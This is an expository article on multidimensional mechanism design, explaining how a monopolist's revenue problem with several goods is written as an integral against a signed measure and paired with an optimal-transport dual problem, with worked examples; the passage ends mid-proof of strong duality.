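# Optimal transport and duality in multidimensional mechanism design: what they solve and where they fail

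## The problem of selling several goods to a buyer with private values

Mechanism design is the study of which rules of trade best serve a goal, such as revenue, when the traders hold private information. The problem is multidimensional when that information consists of several numbers. In the standard case, a monopolist sells several goods to a buyer who has a private value for each. The monopolist may sell the goods one by one, in bundles, or as lottery tickets, and wants the menu of offers that earns the most on average.

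Economists have known since the early 1980s that a seller with a single good maximizes revenue by setting a fixed price. For two or more goods, nobody has a general formula, and for a long time researchers had no general way even to check that a proposed menu was optimal. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2017), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, supplied one by pairing the seller's problem with a problem from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one place to another at least cost. The least cost in the transport problem equals the highest revenue in the selling problem, so a plan for moving mass can prove that a menu is optimal. Economists came to optimal transport late. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, counted 676 economics papers since 1990 that contain the phrase, more than half of them from 2021 to 2025.

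### The model

A seller owns n goods that cost nothing to produce and are worth nothing to the seller if unsold. A single buyer has additive values, meaning that good i is worth xᵢ ≥ 0 to the buyer and any set of goods is worth the sum of its members' values. The list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the buyer's type. The buyer knows x, while the seller knows only the probability distribution F from which x is drawn. Both are risk neutral, and each unit of money paid or received changes their payoffs by one unit, so a 50 percent chance of getting a good worth 6 is worth 3 to the buyer.

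In a direct mechanism the buyer reports a type, truthfully or not, and two functions settle the rest. After a report of x, the buyer receives good i with probability qᵢ(x) and pays t(x). The vector q(x) is the allocation. A buyer of type x who tells the truth ends up with the utility

u(x) = q(x)·x − t(x),

where q(x)·x is short for q₁(x)x₁ + … + qₙ(x)xₙ. The mechanism is incentive compatible (IC) if no type gains by reporting another, that is, if u(x) ≥ q(y)·x − t(y) for all types x and y. It is individually rational (IR) if no type loses by taking part, that is, if u(x) ≥ 0 for all x.

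The seller loses nothing by considering only such mechanisms. Under the revelation principle, any selling procedure, however roundabout, has a counterpart in which the buyer simply reports a type, does best by telling the truth, and gets the same goods for the same money. Real sellers do not ask customers to recite their values, of course. They post a menu, and a menu amounts to the same thing: it is the set of all pairs (q(x), t(x)), from which the buyer picks the best one. Take the menu with good 1 at price 1, good 2 at price 2, both goods at price 4, and the option of buying nothing. The buyer's utility function is then

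u(x) = max{0, x₁ − 1, x₂ − 2, x₁ + x₂ − 4}.

A menu option that delivers some good with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is a lottery. Hart and Nisan (2012) point out in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* that if the goods are divisible, this number can instead represent a quantity.

### Rochet's characterization

The utility function just written down is a maximum of linear functions. Something similar holds for every IC mechanism, and it lets the seller forget about q and t altogether. The result goes back to a ten-page note of 1987 by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, and Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, surveys what others have since made of it. For additive values it reads as follows. A function u is the utility function of some IC and IR mechanism exactly when it is nonnegative, convex, increasing (it never falls when a value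 rises) and 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ₁ norm, which means that

u(x) − u(y) ≤ |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ| for all x and y.

The allocation is the gradient of u, the vector of its partial derivatives, wherever u is differentiable. Because u is convex, the gradient exists almost everywhere.

The proof takes a few lines in each direction. Start from an IC mechanism. A type y who reports x gets q(x)·y − t(x), and IC puts u(y) at or above this. Replacing t(x) by q(x)·x − u(x) gives the supporting-plane inequality:

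u(y) ≥ u(x) + q(x)·(y − x) for all x and y.

As a function of y, the right-hand side is a plane that touches u at x and never rises above it. A function with such a plane at every point is convex, so u is convex. Where u is differentiable, its gradient equals the slope of the plane, so ∇u(x) = q(x). If y is at least as large as x in every coordinate, then q(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 because probabilities are nonnegative, and therefore u(y) ≥ u(x). Rearranging the inequality gives u(x) − u(y) ≤ q(x)·(x − y), whose right-hand side is at most the ℓ₁ distance between x and y because each probability is between 0 and 1.

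For the converse, take any u with the four properties. At each x, let q(x) be the slope of a plane that supports u there. Because u is increasing and 1-Lipschitz, we can choose this slope with all its coordinates between 0 and 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Set t(x) = q(x)·x − u(x). A type x who reports y obtains q(y)·x − t(y) = u(y) + q(y)·(x − y), which is at most u(x) because u is convex, so the buyer gains nothing by lying. IR holds because u ≥ 0. Hart and Reny (2015) prove both directions this way in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*. At the kinks of u, where the buyer is indifferent between options, they break ties in the seller's favour.

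So the seller's problem has a single unknown. The payment of type x is ∇u(x)·x − u(x), and with f as the density of F the expected revenue is

∫ (∇u(x)·x − u(x)) f(x) dx,

which the seller maximizes over all functions u with the four properties. The objective is linear in u. All the difficulty sits in the constraints, above all in convexity, which is what remains of incentive compatibility.

Rochet's 1987 theorem is more general and covers any buyer whose utility is the value of an outcome minus a payment, whatever form the value takes. Write b(i, y) for the value that type i places on outcome y, and suppose the seller wants to give outcome yᵢ to type i. Some prices make every type choose its intended outcome if and only if the terms b(j, yᵢ) − b(i, yᵢ), one for each step from a type i to the next type j, sum to at most zero around every closed cycle of types. This condition, called cyclical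 monotonicity, is necessary because IC makes each term at most the utility of j minus the utility of i, and these differences cancel around a cycle. In the additive case, the theorem reduces to an older one by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar on the gradients of convex functions.

### One good

With one good, u is a convex function on a line whose slope q(x) climbs from somewhere at or above 0 to somewhere at or below 1. A rising function with values between 0 and 1 is also what a cumulative probability distribution looks like, and this coincidence solves the problem. Let the seller draw a price p at random in such a way that p lies at or below x with probability q(x), and let the buyer take or leave that price. Type x then gets the good with probability q(x), just as in the original mechanism. Every IC mechanism for one good is therefore equivalent to a random posted price, apart from a constant payment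 to the buyer that the seller would rather keep. Its revenue is an average of the revenues of fixed prices, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The best revenue is

max over p of p·(1 − F(p)),

and lotteries are useless. Roger Myerson derived this in 1981 as a special case of his theory of auctions, and John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser reached the same conclusion about a single buyer in 1983.

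An example from Hart and Reny illustrates the averaging. The buyer's value is 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the seller offers a half chance of the good for 1/2 or the good outright for 2. A buyer with value 1 takes the lottery, a buyer with value 3 buys the good outright, and expected revenue is 5/6. This is the average of the 2/3 that a price of 1 would earn and the 1 that a price of 3 would earn, so the seller would do better to charge 3.

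Myerson's own route runs through what he called virtual values. Raising the probability with which type x gets the good creates extra value x, but it also steepens u at x and so lifts the utility of every higher type, and the seller pays for that. Per buyer of type x, the net gain is

x − (1 − F(x))/f(x),

the virtual value of x. If it increases with x (such distributions are called regular), the best price is the point where it crosses zero. For a value uniform between 0 and 1 the virtual value is 2x − 1, the price is 1/2 and the revenue is 1/4.

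This calculation requires knowing in advance which types are "higher". With several goods, types have no natural order, and Rochet stresses that the set of lies the seller must guard against then depends on the allocation itself. The formula for a type's virtual value therefore depends on the allocation the seller is trying to find.

### Several goods

Suppose a buyer's values for two goods, x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller earns more by offering the goods only as a bundle than by selling them separately. Selling them separately yields at most 0.5 in expected revenue, with each good priced at 1/2. If the bundle's price p is at most 1, the buyer declines when x₁ + x₂ < p, which happens with probability p²/2, so expected revenue is p(1 − p²/2). This is largest at p = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, where it is about 0.544. *Bounding the Optimal Revenue of Selling Multiple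 Goods* (Giannakopoulos, 2014) gives the corresponding formulas for any number of uniform goods.

But bundling is not always better. The table compares this case with three examples from Hart and Nisan, all with two goods whose values are independent and follow the same distribution.

| Value of each good | Revenue, sold separately | Revenue, grand bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 2 | 2.25 |
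| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.544 |

When the values are 1 or 2, every buyer except the one who values both goods at 1 will pay 3 for the bundle. When the values are 0 or 1, the best bundle price is 1, so a buyer who wants both goods gets the second for free. When the values are 0, 1 or 2, selling separately and bundling earn the same revenue, but offering either good alone for 2 or both for 3 earns more, 13/9 or about 1.44. For uniform values, the best menu also offers each good alone and the bundle, each at its own price.

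With several goods, lotteries can also raise revenue. Hart and Reny give a small example with three equally likely types, (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The best menu offers both goods for 5, good 2 for 2, and a ticket costing 1/2 that gives good 1 with probability 1/2. It earns 5/2 on average, against 7/3 for the best menu without lotteries. Type (3, 3) gets a utility of exactly 1 from each of the three options. If the seller replaced the ticket with good 1 itself at price 1, this type would gain 2 by taking it, and the bundle price would have to drop to 4. If the seller withdrew the ticket, type (1, 0) would buy nothing, yet the bundle price could not go up, because good 2 at price 2 would still tempt type (3, 3). The ticket therefore earns 1/2 from type (1, 0) without lowering the bundle price. With a single good, a lottery never raises the seller's maximum revenue, since only one alternative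 tempts each type and removing it lets the seller charge more. The utility function u of this menu is not an average of any two other feasible ones, so the argument that ruled out lotteries for one good does not apply.

A finite menu of lotteries may not maximize revenue. In *Mechanism Design via Optimal Transport*, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2015) give an example of two goods with independent values for which the optimal menu contains a continuum of lotteries.

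A seller can even earn less from a buyer who values the goods more. This is impossible with one good, because IC forces higher types to pay at least as much as lower ones. Shifting probability towards higher values therefore cannot reduce revenue under any IC mechanism. Hart and Reny's counterexample for two goods uses the menu introduced above, with good 1 at price 1, good 2 at price 2 and both at price 4.

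| Type | Probability | Purchase | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | good 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 − α | good 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | α | good 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1/2 | both | 4 |

Revenue is 11/4 − α. As α grows, buyers of type (1, 2) become buyers of type (2, 2), who value good 1 more and switch to it. Good 1 is cheaper, so the seller earns less from them. This menu remains optimal for α up to 1/12, so the maximal revenue also falls over this range.

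Hart and Reny prove optimality here with a small duality argument. They multiply six of the IC and IR inequalities by nonnegative weights and add them up. With these weights, the payments combine into exactly the expected revenue. The remaining terms contain only probabilities and cannot exceed 11/4 − α, so no IC and IR mechanism can earn more. The weights are a dual certificate, which anyone can verify by arithmetic without searching through other menus.

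Revenue can fall even without the correlation between the two values in this example. Hart and Reny found a second case with independent and identically distributed goods, though the drop is tiny, from 69.47145 to 69.47126, and finding it required solving the linear program by computer. They also showed that revenue cannot fall if the original optimal menu has no lotteries and its prices depend only on how many goods the buyer takes, or if its prices are submodular, which roughly means that adding a good costs less the more the buyer already has. A seller who avoids menus under which higher types sometimes pay less can lose a lot of revenue. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) shows that menus without this feature earn at most k times the revenue of selling k goods separately, and that for some distributions of values every such menu earns a bounded amount while the optimal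 revenue is infinite.

A seller loses fairly little by using a simple mechanism if the buyer's values are independent. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, proved that for any number of independent goods the optimal revenue is at most 2.5 times what the better of separate sale and grand bundling earns. For two independent goods with the same distribution, they found that the exact worst-case ratio of optimal revenue to revenue from separate sale is about 1.2785, so selling separately always earns at least about 78 percent of the optimum. If values are correlated, even the best menu without lotteries may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum, as Hart and Nisan report. Such guarantees limit the loss but don't identify the best menu for a given distribution. Identifying it requires certificates like Hart and Reny's, in a form that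 also works for a continuum of types.

### Optimal transport

Two bakeries and two shops stand along a straight road. Bakery A, at kilometre 0, has 1 load of bread, and bakery B, at kilometre 4, has 3. Shop C, at kilometre 1, needs 2 loads, and so does shop D, at kilometre 6. Carrying one load one kilometre costs 1. A transport plan is how much bread goes from each bakery to each shop, and the problem is to find the cheapest plan that uses up the supplies and meets the demands.

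Let θ be the amount that goes from A to D. Supplies and demands determine the rest: 1 − θ goes from A to C, 1 + θ from B to C, and 2 − θ from B to D. The distances for these four routes, in the same order, are 6, 1, 3 and 2, so the total cost is 6θ + (1 − θ) + 3(1 + θ) + 2(2 − θ) = 8 + 6θ. The minimum total cost is 8, at θ = 0.

With more routes one cannot read off the answer like this, and prices take over. Imagine a haulier who offers to buy the bread at the bakeries and sell it at the shops. The haulier may set any prices, as long as the price at a shop never exceeds the price at a bakery by more than the cost of the route between them; otherwise the owners would do their own carrying. Take any transport plan and any such prices. On each route the cost per load is at least the price difference. Multiplying by the loads carried and adding over all routes gives

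cost of the plan ≥ (value of all demands at shop prices) − (value of all supplies at bakery prices).

The right-hand side, the haulier's profit, does not depend on the plan, so it is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The dual problem is to find the highest such bound. Prices of 2 at A, 0 at B, 3 at C and 2 at D satisfy all four limits and give a profit of 2·3 + 2·2 − 1·2 − 3·0 = 8. Since a plan with cost 8 exists, the plan and the prices are both optimal.

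On the three routes in use (A to C, B to C, B to D), the price difference equals the cost. On the unused route from A to D, the price difference is 0, below the cost of 6. A plan and a set of admissible prices are both optimal, with equal values, exactly when the price difference equals the cost on every route in use. This condition is called complementary slackness.

Fahli and Galichon set out the same theory for continuous distributions of supply and demand. A plan is a joint distribution over origins and destinations whose marginals are the supply and the demand. If the space is compact and the cost continuous, an optimal plan and optimal prices exist, and the least cost equals the highest dual value. They also describe optimal plans without mentioning prices, as those in which no swapping of destinations around a cycle of routes lowers the total cost. This is cyclical monotonicity, the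 same condition that determines in Rochet's theorem which allocations a seller can bring about with prices.

When the cost is a distance, as on the road, the dual simplifies. A single price function p, defined at every location, is enough, and the only restriction on it is that |p(x) − p(y)| never exceeds the distance between x and y. In the example p rises from 2 to 3 over the first kilometre, falls to 0 at kilometre 4 and climbs back to 2 at kilometre 6, nowhere more steeply than 1 per kilometre. The general statement is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

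least transport cost = max over 1-Lipschitz p of ∫ p d(supply) − ∫ p d(demand).

In this version, p is high where mass starts and low where it ends, the reverse of the haulier's prices. Replacing p with −p converts one version into the other and preserves the Lipschitz condition.

### Convex dominance

The buyer's utility function is 1-Lipschitz too, in the ℓ₁ distance, so it could play the part of p in a transport problem between types. But it must also be increasing and convex, and the prices in Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality need be neither. To bring in these two requirements, Daskalakis and colleagues compare measures using increasing convex functions only. A measure α convexly dominates a measure β if

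∫ u dα ≥ ∫ u dβ for every continuous, increasing and convex function u.

For example, half a unit of mass at 0 and half a unit at 2 convexly dominate one unit at 1, because (u(0) + u(2))/2 ≥ u(1) for every convex u. The definition also applies to signed measures, which can have negative mass in some places.

Two operations on positive mass turn a measure into one that dominates it. The first moves mass to a point that is at least as large in every coordinate, which raises the integral of u because u is increasing. The second spreads the mass at a point around it without changing the average position, which raises the integral because u is convex. By a theorem of Volker Strassen, whenever α convexly dominates β, some combination of these operations turns β into α. Replacing a measure with one that dominates it is called sweeping.

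Many pairs of measures are not comparable. For example, if one measure puts mass 1 at the point 1 and another puts mass 0.5 at each of the points 0 and 1.5, neither dominates the other. The first has the larger integral for u(x) = x (1 against 0.75), while the second has the larger integral for u(x) = max{x − 1, 0} (0.25 against 0).

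## Writing revenue as an integral against a signed measure

Applying convex dominance to the seller's problem requires writing revenue as an integral of u against a measure. Revenue is initially the integral of (∇u(x)·x − u(x)) f(x), which also contains the gradient of u, but integration by parts removes it. Preston McAfee and John McMillan took this step for a seller of several goods in 1988, and Daskalakis and colleagues combined the resulting terms into one signed measure μ, which they call the transformed measure. Revenue then becomes ∫ u dμ, where μ depends only on the distribution of types and u only on the mechanism.

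### The derivation

Suppose the types fill a box X, in which the value of good i runs from aᵢ ≥ 0 to bᵢ. Write a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for the lowest type. Take one good i and hold the values of the other goods fixed. Integration by parts along the line from aᵢ to bᵢ gives

∫ xᵢ (∂u/∂xᵢ) f dxᵢ = [u xᵢ f] − ∫ u (f + xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ,

where the bracket stands for the value of u xᵢ f at the upper end of the line minus its value at the lower end. Integrating over the other goods' values turns these two ends into two opposite faces of the box. Adding up the results for all n goods gives

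∫_X (∇u·x) f dx = ∫_∂X u f (x·ν) dσ − ∫_X u (∇f·x + n f) dx.

Here ∂X is the surface of the box, dσ measures area on it (length, if there are two goods), and ν is its outward unit normal. The product x·ν equals bᵢ on the face where xᵢ = bᵢ and −aᵢ on the opposite face. The formula comes from applying the divergence theorem to the vector field u f x.

Revenue also contains the term −∫ u f dx, which raises the coefficient n to n + 1:

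revenue = ∫_∂X u f (x·ν) dσ − ∫_X u (∇f·x + (n + 1) f) dx.

The right-hand side already integrates u against a signed measure. To find the total mass of that measure, set u = 1 everywhere. This is the utility function of a seller who delivers no goods and hands every buyer one unit of money, so revenue is −1, and −1 is therefore the total mass. Daskalakis and colleagues add a point mass of +1 at the lowest type, which brings the total to zero. For any set A of types, the transformed measure is

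μ(A) = ∫_{∂X∩A} f (x·ν) dσ − ∫_A (∇f·x + (n + 1) f) dx + (1 if A contains a, otherwise 0).

Because of the added point mass, revenue equals ∫ u dμ − u(a). At any optimum, u(a) = 0. Type a has the lowest utility because u is increasing, so if u(a) were positive, the seller could charge every type u(a) more. No type would change its choice, every utility would stay nonnegative, and revenue would rise by u(a).

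The constraint u ≥ 0 can now go as well. Adding a constant to u does not change ∫ u dμ, because μ has total mass zero, so any candidate u can be shifted until u(a) = 0. The seller's problem becomes

maximize ∫_X u dμ over all increasing, convex functions u that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ₁ norm.

Zero total mass also means that the positive and negative parts of μ have equal mass, as a transport problem requires of its supply and demand.

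### One uniform good

If the buyer's value for a single good is uniform between 0 and 1, then f = 1 and f′ = 0, so μ has density −2 between 0 and 1. It also has a point mass of 1 · f(1) = 1 at 1. The boundary term at 0 is zero, so the only mass there is the point mass of +1. The total mass is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

A posted price p gives the buyer the utility u(x) = max{x − p, 0}. The mass at 0 contributes nothing, because u(0) = 0. The mass at 1 contributes 1 − p, and the interior contributes −2 times the area (1 − p)²/2 under u. Altogether,

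∫ u dμ = (1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

which is the price times the probability of a sale. At p = 1/2 the two terms are 1/2 and −1/4, and revenue is 1/4. Only the total has this meaning. The single type 1 contributes 1/2 to the integral, although a buyer of exactly that type turns up with probability zero and brings in nothing on average.

For one good with any smooth density, the mass that μ places above a type x is

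b f(b) − ∫ₓᵇ (y f′(y) + 2f(y)) dy = x f(x) − (1 − F(x)),

which is Myerson's virtual value of x multiplied by the density f(x). The transformed measure therefore contains the same information as virtual values when there is one good (and virtual values also yield the solution of the dual problem in that case). Its definition, though, never refers to "higher" types, so it carries over to several goods without change.

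### Two uniform goods

For two independent goods, each uniform between 0 and 1, the density f is again 1 and its gradient is 0. The signed measure has density −3 in the interior of the square. It has density +1 per unit of length on the right and top edges, where x·ν = 1, and none on the left and bottom edges, where x·ν = 0. With the point mass of +1 at the origin, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0.

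Selling each good separately at price 1/2 gives the buyer u(x) = max{x₁ − 1/2, 0} + max{x₂ − 1/2, 0}. The average of max{x₁ − 1/2, 0} is 1/8. The integral of u over the top edge, where x₂ = 1, is therefore 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, and the integral over the right edge is the same. The interior contributes −3 · (1/8 + 1/8) = −3/4. The sum is 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2, the revenue found earlier.

Other distributions spread the mass differently. The table gives the total mass on each part of the box.

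| Values | Lowest type | Interior | Each upper edge | Each lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one good, uniform on [0, 1] | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| two goods, uniform on [0, 1] | +1 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| two goods, uniform on [c, c + 1] | +1 | −3 | c + 1 | −c |
| two goods, each with density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1] | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For one good, the "edges" are the two end points. In the last row, the interior density is f(x)[1/(1 − x₁) + 1/(1 − x₂) − 5], which is negative near the origin and positive near the two upper edges. In the uniform case, there is positive mass on the edges because f drops suddenly to zero there. When f falls to zero gradually, this mass spreads into the interior.

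### What the mass measures

Revenue is linear in u, so replacing u with u + h changes revenue by ∫ h dμ, provided that h(a) = 0 and u + h is still feasible. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore interpret μ as the marginal change in revenue when the seller leaves more rent (utility) to a set of types.

This reading explains the numbers in the uniform case. With one good, raising u slightly only on a small interval around an interior type x makes u steeper just below x and flatter just above. The seller then delivers the good more often to types slightly below x and less often to types slightly above x, who would have paid slightly more. This shift lowers revenue by one unit per unit of utility added, and the added utility itself lowers it by another, so the density is −2. With n goods, the shift occurs once for each good, so the density is −(n + 1). At the top type, there are no higher types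 to lose the good, so only the gain remains and the mass is positive.

A bump in u like this is not feasible by itself, because it destroys convexity. Feasible changes combine many such adjustments, and the most familiar are price changes. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (Chen and Gui, 2025) bases a theory of the multiproduct monopolist on price changes. A small increase in the price of a bundle lowers the utility of everyone who buys it by the amount of the increase, so the marginal revenue is −μ(D), where D is the set of types who buy the bundle.

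Take the two uniform goods again, and suppose the seller offers only the grand bundle, at a price p of at most 1. The buyers include everyone on the two upper edges, whose mass is 2, and a part of the square with area 1 − p²/2. Marginal revenue is therefore

−μ(D) = 3(1 − p²/2) − 2 = 1 − 3p²/2.

This is the derivative of the bundle's revenue p(1 − p²/2), and it is zero at p = √(2/3), the best price for a seller who offers only the bundle. Determining whether the seller should offer anything else requires considering other changes in u.

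Chen and Gui also found a case in which the formula −μ(D) holds for price changes in one direction only. If the types who are indifferent between a bundle and some other option have nonzero mass, raising the bundle's price and lowering it have different marginal effects. In their example, values are uniform on [c, c + 1] with c > 0, and the indifferent types lie on a lower edge, which has negative mass. An optimal price then satisfies two inequalities, one for each direction, and marginal revenue need not be zero.

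### What the derivation assumes

The first step of the derivation uses linear utility, which makes the payment ∇u(x)·x − u(x) linear in u. If the buyer's value were nonlinear in the type or the allocation, the payment would generally be nonlinear in ∇u, and no fixed measure could represent revenue.

The seller's payoff must also be linear in the allocation, but it may include more than the buyer's payment. In Paramahamsa (2026), *Screening with advertisements*, a platform sells a service with or without advertisements, and an advertiser pays it k whenever a user sees them. A user's type consists of a value x₁ for the service and a value x₂ ≤ 0 for the advertisements. The derivation still works with x₂ + k in place of x₂ wherever x₂ multiplies the gradient. On the edge x₂ = b₂, which contains the users most tolerant of advertisements, the measure has density (b₂ + k) f. This is positive when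 k exceeds |b₂|, the amount these users would pay to avoid the advertisements. Leaving rent to tolerant users who currently buy nothing can then raise revenue, and Paramahamsa proves that selling only the ad-free service at its best price is no longer optimal. A constant production cost per unit enters in the same way with the opposite sign. A cost that rises more than proportionally with quality makes the objective nonlinear in u.

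The derivation differentiates f, so the distribution must have a differentiable density. A distribution on finitely many types has no density and requires a finite linear program, such as Hart and Reny's. The requirement that the derivatives be bounded guarantees that μ has finite positive and negative mass, but it is not necessary. For example, for one good with density 1/(2√x) on the interval from 0 to 1, f and its derivative are unbounded near 0, but μ is still finite, with mass +1 at 0, +1/2 at 1 and a total of −3/2 in between.

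By contrast, u can have kinks. Except in trivial cases, the utility function of every menu with finitely many options has them. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, prove the revenue identity on the unit square for every Lipschitz function, convex or not. Such a function is the integral of its derivative along each horizontal or vertical line, which is all that integration by parts requires of it.

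If the box is unbounded, the integral against μ can understate revenue. Suppose the value of one good has density f(x) = 1/(1 + x)² on all x ≥ 0. A price p then earns p/(1 + p). The recipe for μ gives a point mass of +1 at 0 and density −2/(1 + x)³ elsewhere. Integrating the buyer's utility u(x) = max{x − p, 0} against μ gives −1/(1 + p), which is too low by 1. The difference is the boundary term u(x) x f(x), which tends to 1 as x grows. To rule this out, Daskalakis and colleagues suggest requiring that x² f(x) tend to zero for each good. Without some condition of this kind, the highest revenue may even be infinite.

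The lowest corner of the box, a, is the type with the lowest value for every good, so it is the worst-off type under every mechanism. If it is willing to take part, so is every other type. The seller can therefore set u(a) = 0 and replace all the participation constraints with one point mass. A triangle of types with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 has no such corner. The boundary and interior terms are still valid there, and Chen and Gui use them for general convex sets of types. They leave out the point mass, so the measure has a total mass of −1, and keep participation as an explicit constraint. The same difficulty arises on a box if buyers' outside options depend on their type, since participation may then bind away from the lowest corner.

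## The transport problem that is dual to revenue

The seller now maximizes ∫ u dμ over increasing, convex functions u that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ₁ norm. If u only had to be 1-Lipschitz, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality would apply, and the maximum would equal the least cost of moving the positive part of μ onto its negative part. For one good with a value uniform between 0 and 1, this cost is 1/2. The unit of mass at 0 fills the lower half of the interval, the unit at 1 fills the upper half, and both travel 1/4 on average. But the best mechanism earns only 1/4. The function |x − 1/2| reaches 1/2, but to give buyers this utility, the seller would have to deliver the good with probability −1 to every type below 1/2.

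Plain transport therefore overestimates revenue, and a correct dual has to lower the cost of some movements of mass. Daskalakis and colleagues found that setting the cost of sweeping to zero is enough.

### The dual problem

Their dual problem has two steps.

1. Replace μ with any measure μ′ that has total mass zero and convexly dominates μ. This costs nothing.
2. Move the positive part of μ′ onto its negative part. Moving one unit from x to y costs the distance ‖x − y‖₁ = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|.

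The problem is to choose μ′ and the transport plan so that the total cost is as small as possible. A single object can record both choices. Let γ be a plan, that is, a nonnegative measure on pairs of types (x, y), and write γ₁ for the mass that leaves each place and γ₂ for the mass that arrives there. The dual problem is then to

minimize ∫ ‖x − y‖₁ dγ(x, y) over all plans γ for which γ₁ − γ₂ convexly dominates μ.

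Sweeping moves positive mass up or spreads it out, and moves negative mass down or gathers it at its mean. Since upward moves have zero transport cost, the cost of an optimal plan comes only from moving positive mass down to lower types.

By the strong duality theorem, the least cost in this problem equals the highest revenue, and an optimal mechanism and an optimal plan both exist.

### No mechanism earns more than a plan costs

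Half of the theorem takes one line. Take any feasible utility function u and any feasible plan γ. Then

∫ u dμ ≤ ∫ u d(γ₁ − γ₂) = ∫ (u(x) − u(y)) dγ(x, y) ≤ ∫ ‖x − y‖₁ dγ(x, y).

The first inequality follows from the definition of convex dominance, because u is increasing and convex. It can fail for |x − 1/2|, which is convex but not increasing, since moving mass up from 0 towards 1/2 lowers the integral. The equality holds because γ₁ and γ₂ are the marginals of γ. The last inequality holds for each pair of points because u is 1-Lipschitz, and integration preserves it because γ is nonnegative.

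The first inequality comes from incentive compatibility and the fact that probabilities cannot be negative. The last comes from limited supply, since the seller cannot deliver a good with probability above 1.

This result, weak duality, means that any feasible plan gives an upper bound on the revenue of every mechanism. In the uniform example, the plan that skips sweeping gives a bound of 1/2, which is valid but too loose to be very useful.

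### Complementary slackness

A mechanism and a plan have the same value exactly when both inequalities hold with equality:

∫ u d(γ₁ − γ₂) = ∫ u dμ, and

u(x) − u(y) = ‖x − y‖₁ for γ-almost every pair (x, y).

In words, sweeping must leave the integral of u unchanged, and wherever the plan carries mass, utility must fall by the full distance. By weak duality, a mechanism and a plan that satisfy both conditions are both optimal. Daskalakis and colleagues translate the conditions into statements about what the seller delivers:

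| Movement of positive mass | Cost | What the mechanism must do |
|---|---|---|
| up in the value of good i | none | never deliver good i to the types in between |
| spreading around the mean | none | offer an option that is best for all the types involved |
| down in the value of good i | the distance | deliver good i for certain to the types in between |

The top row follows because u never falls when a value rises. If mass moves up from x to y without changing the integral, then u(x) = u(y), so u is constant on the box between them and its slope there is zero. Spreading mass leaves the integral unchanged only if u is linear across the points that receive it.

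For the bottom row, one first has to rule out that the paid step moves mass up in any coordinate. Suppose it carries mass from x to y and xᵢ < yᵢ for some good i. Let z be the type that has the larger of the two values for each good. Then u(x) ≤ u(z), and z is closer to y than x is, so

u(x) − u(y) ≤ u(z) − u(y) ≤ ‖z − y‖₁ < ‖x − y‖₁,

which contradicts the slackness condition. So x is at least as large as y in every coordinate, and u can fall by the full distance only if its slope is 1 in every coordinate in which the two differ.

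Lotteries are harder to handle because, where the buyer receives good i with probability strictly between 0 and 1, mass can move up or down in the value of good i only by spreading.

### One uniform good, completed

In the uniform example, μ consists of +1 at 0, +1 at 1 and density −2 in between. Between 0 and 1/2 there is a negative mass of exactly 1. Moving the unit at 0 upward, evenly over this half, cancels it at no cost. What remains is the unit at 1 and a negative mass of 1 spread over the upper half. Carrying the unit down onto it costs

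∫ 2(1 − y) dy from 1/2 to 1 = 1/4.

A posted price of 1/2 also earns 1/4, so the price and the transport plan are both optimal. The slackness conditions also hold, because mass moves up where the buyer gets nothing and down where the buyer gets the good.

The plan also shows that no other mechanism is optimal. Any optimal u must satisfy the slackness conditions with this plan, so it is constant on the lower half and has slope 1 on the upper half.

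### Why the two values are always equal

With one good, the equality has an elementary proof for any smooth distribution on [0, 1]. For a posted price c, the integral of max{x − c, 0} against μ is the revenue R(c) = c(1 − F(c)). Every increasing convex function on the interval is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions of the form max{x − c, 0}, so μ′ dominates μ exactly when the integral of max{x − c, 0} against μ′ is at least R(c) for every c.

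Let g(t) be the mass that μ′ places above t. This is also the net amount that has to pass down through t in the transport step, so the transport cost is the integral of |g|. The integral of max{x − c, 0} against μ′ equals ∫ g(t) dt from c to 1. The dual problem is now to choose g to minimize the integral of |g|, subject to the integral of g from c to 1 being at least R(c) for every c.

The cost is at least the maximum of R. To reach this bound, let M(c) be the best revenue from any price at or above c, and set g = −M′. Since M never rises, g is nonnegative. Its integral from c to 1 is M(c), which is at least R(c), and its total integral is M(0), the maximum of R. So the least transport cost equals the revenue of the best posted price. If the distribution is regular, g(t) is the virtual value of t times the density wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere. Daskalakis and colleagues describe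 the optimal plan the same way, with each buyer passing down mass equal to the buyer's virtual value.

With several goods, there is no single line along which to integrate, so proving that the primal and dual optimal values are equal requires a general theorem. In linear programs with finitely many variables and constraints, the two values are equal whenever either is finite, but in infinite programs they can differ.

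The original proof, in the *Supplement to "Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist"* by Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2017), uses Fenchel–Rockafellar duality. This theorem turns the minimum of a sum of two convex functions into the maximum of an expression in their transforms, provided that at some point both are finite and one of them is continuous. The two functions here act on continuous functions h(x, y) of pairs of types:

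- One is 0 if h(x, y) ≥ −‖x − y‖₁ for all pairs, and infinite otherwise. This encodes the limit on supply.
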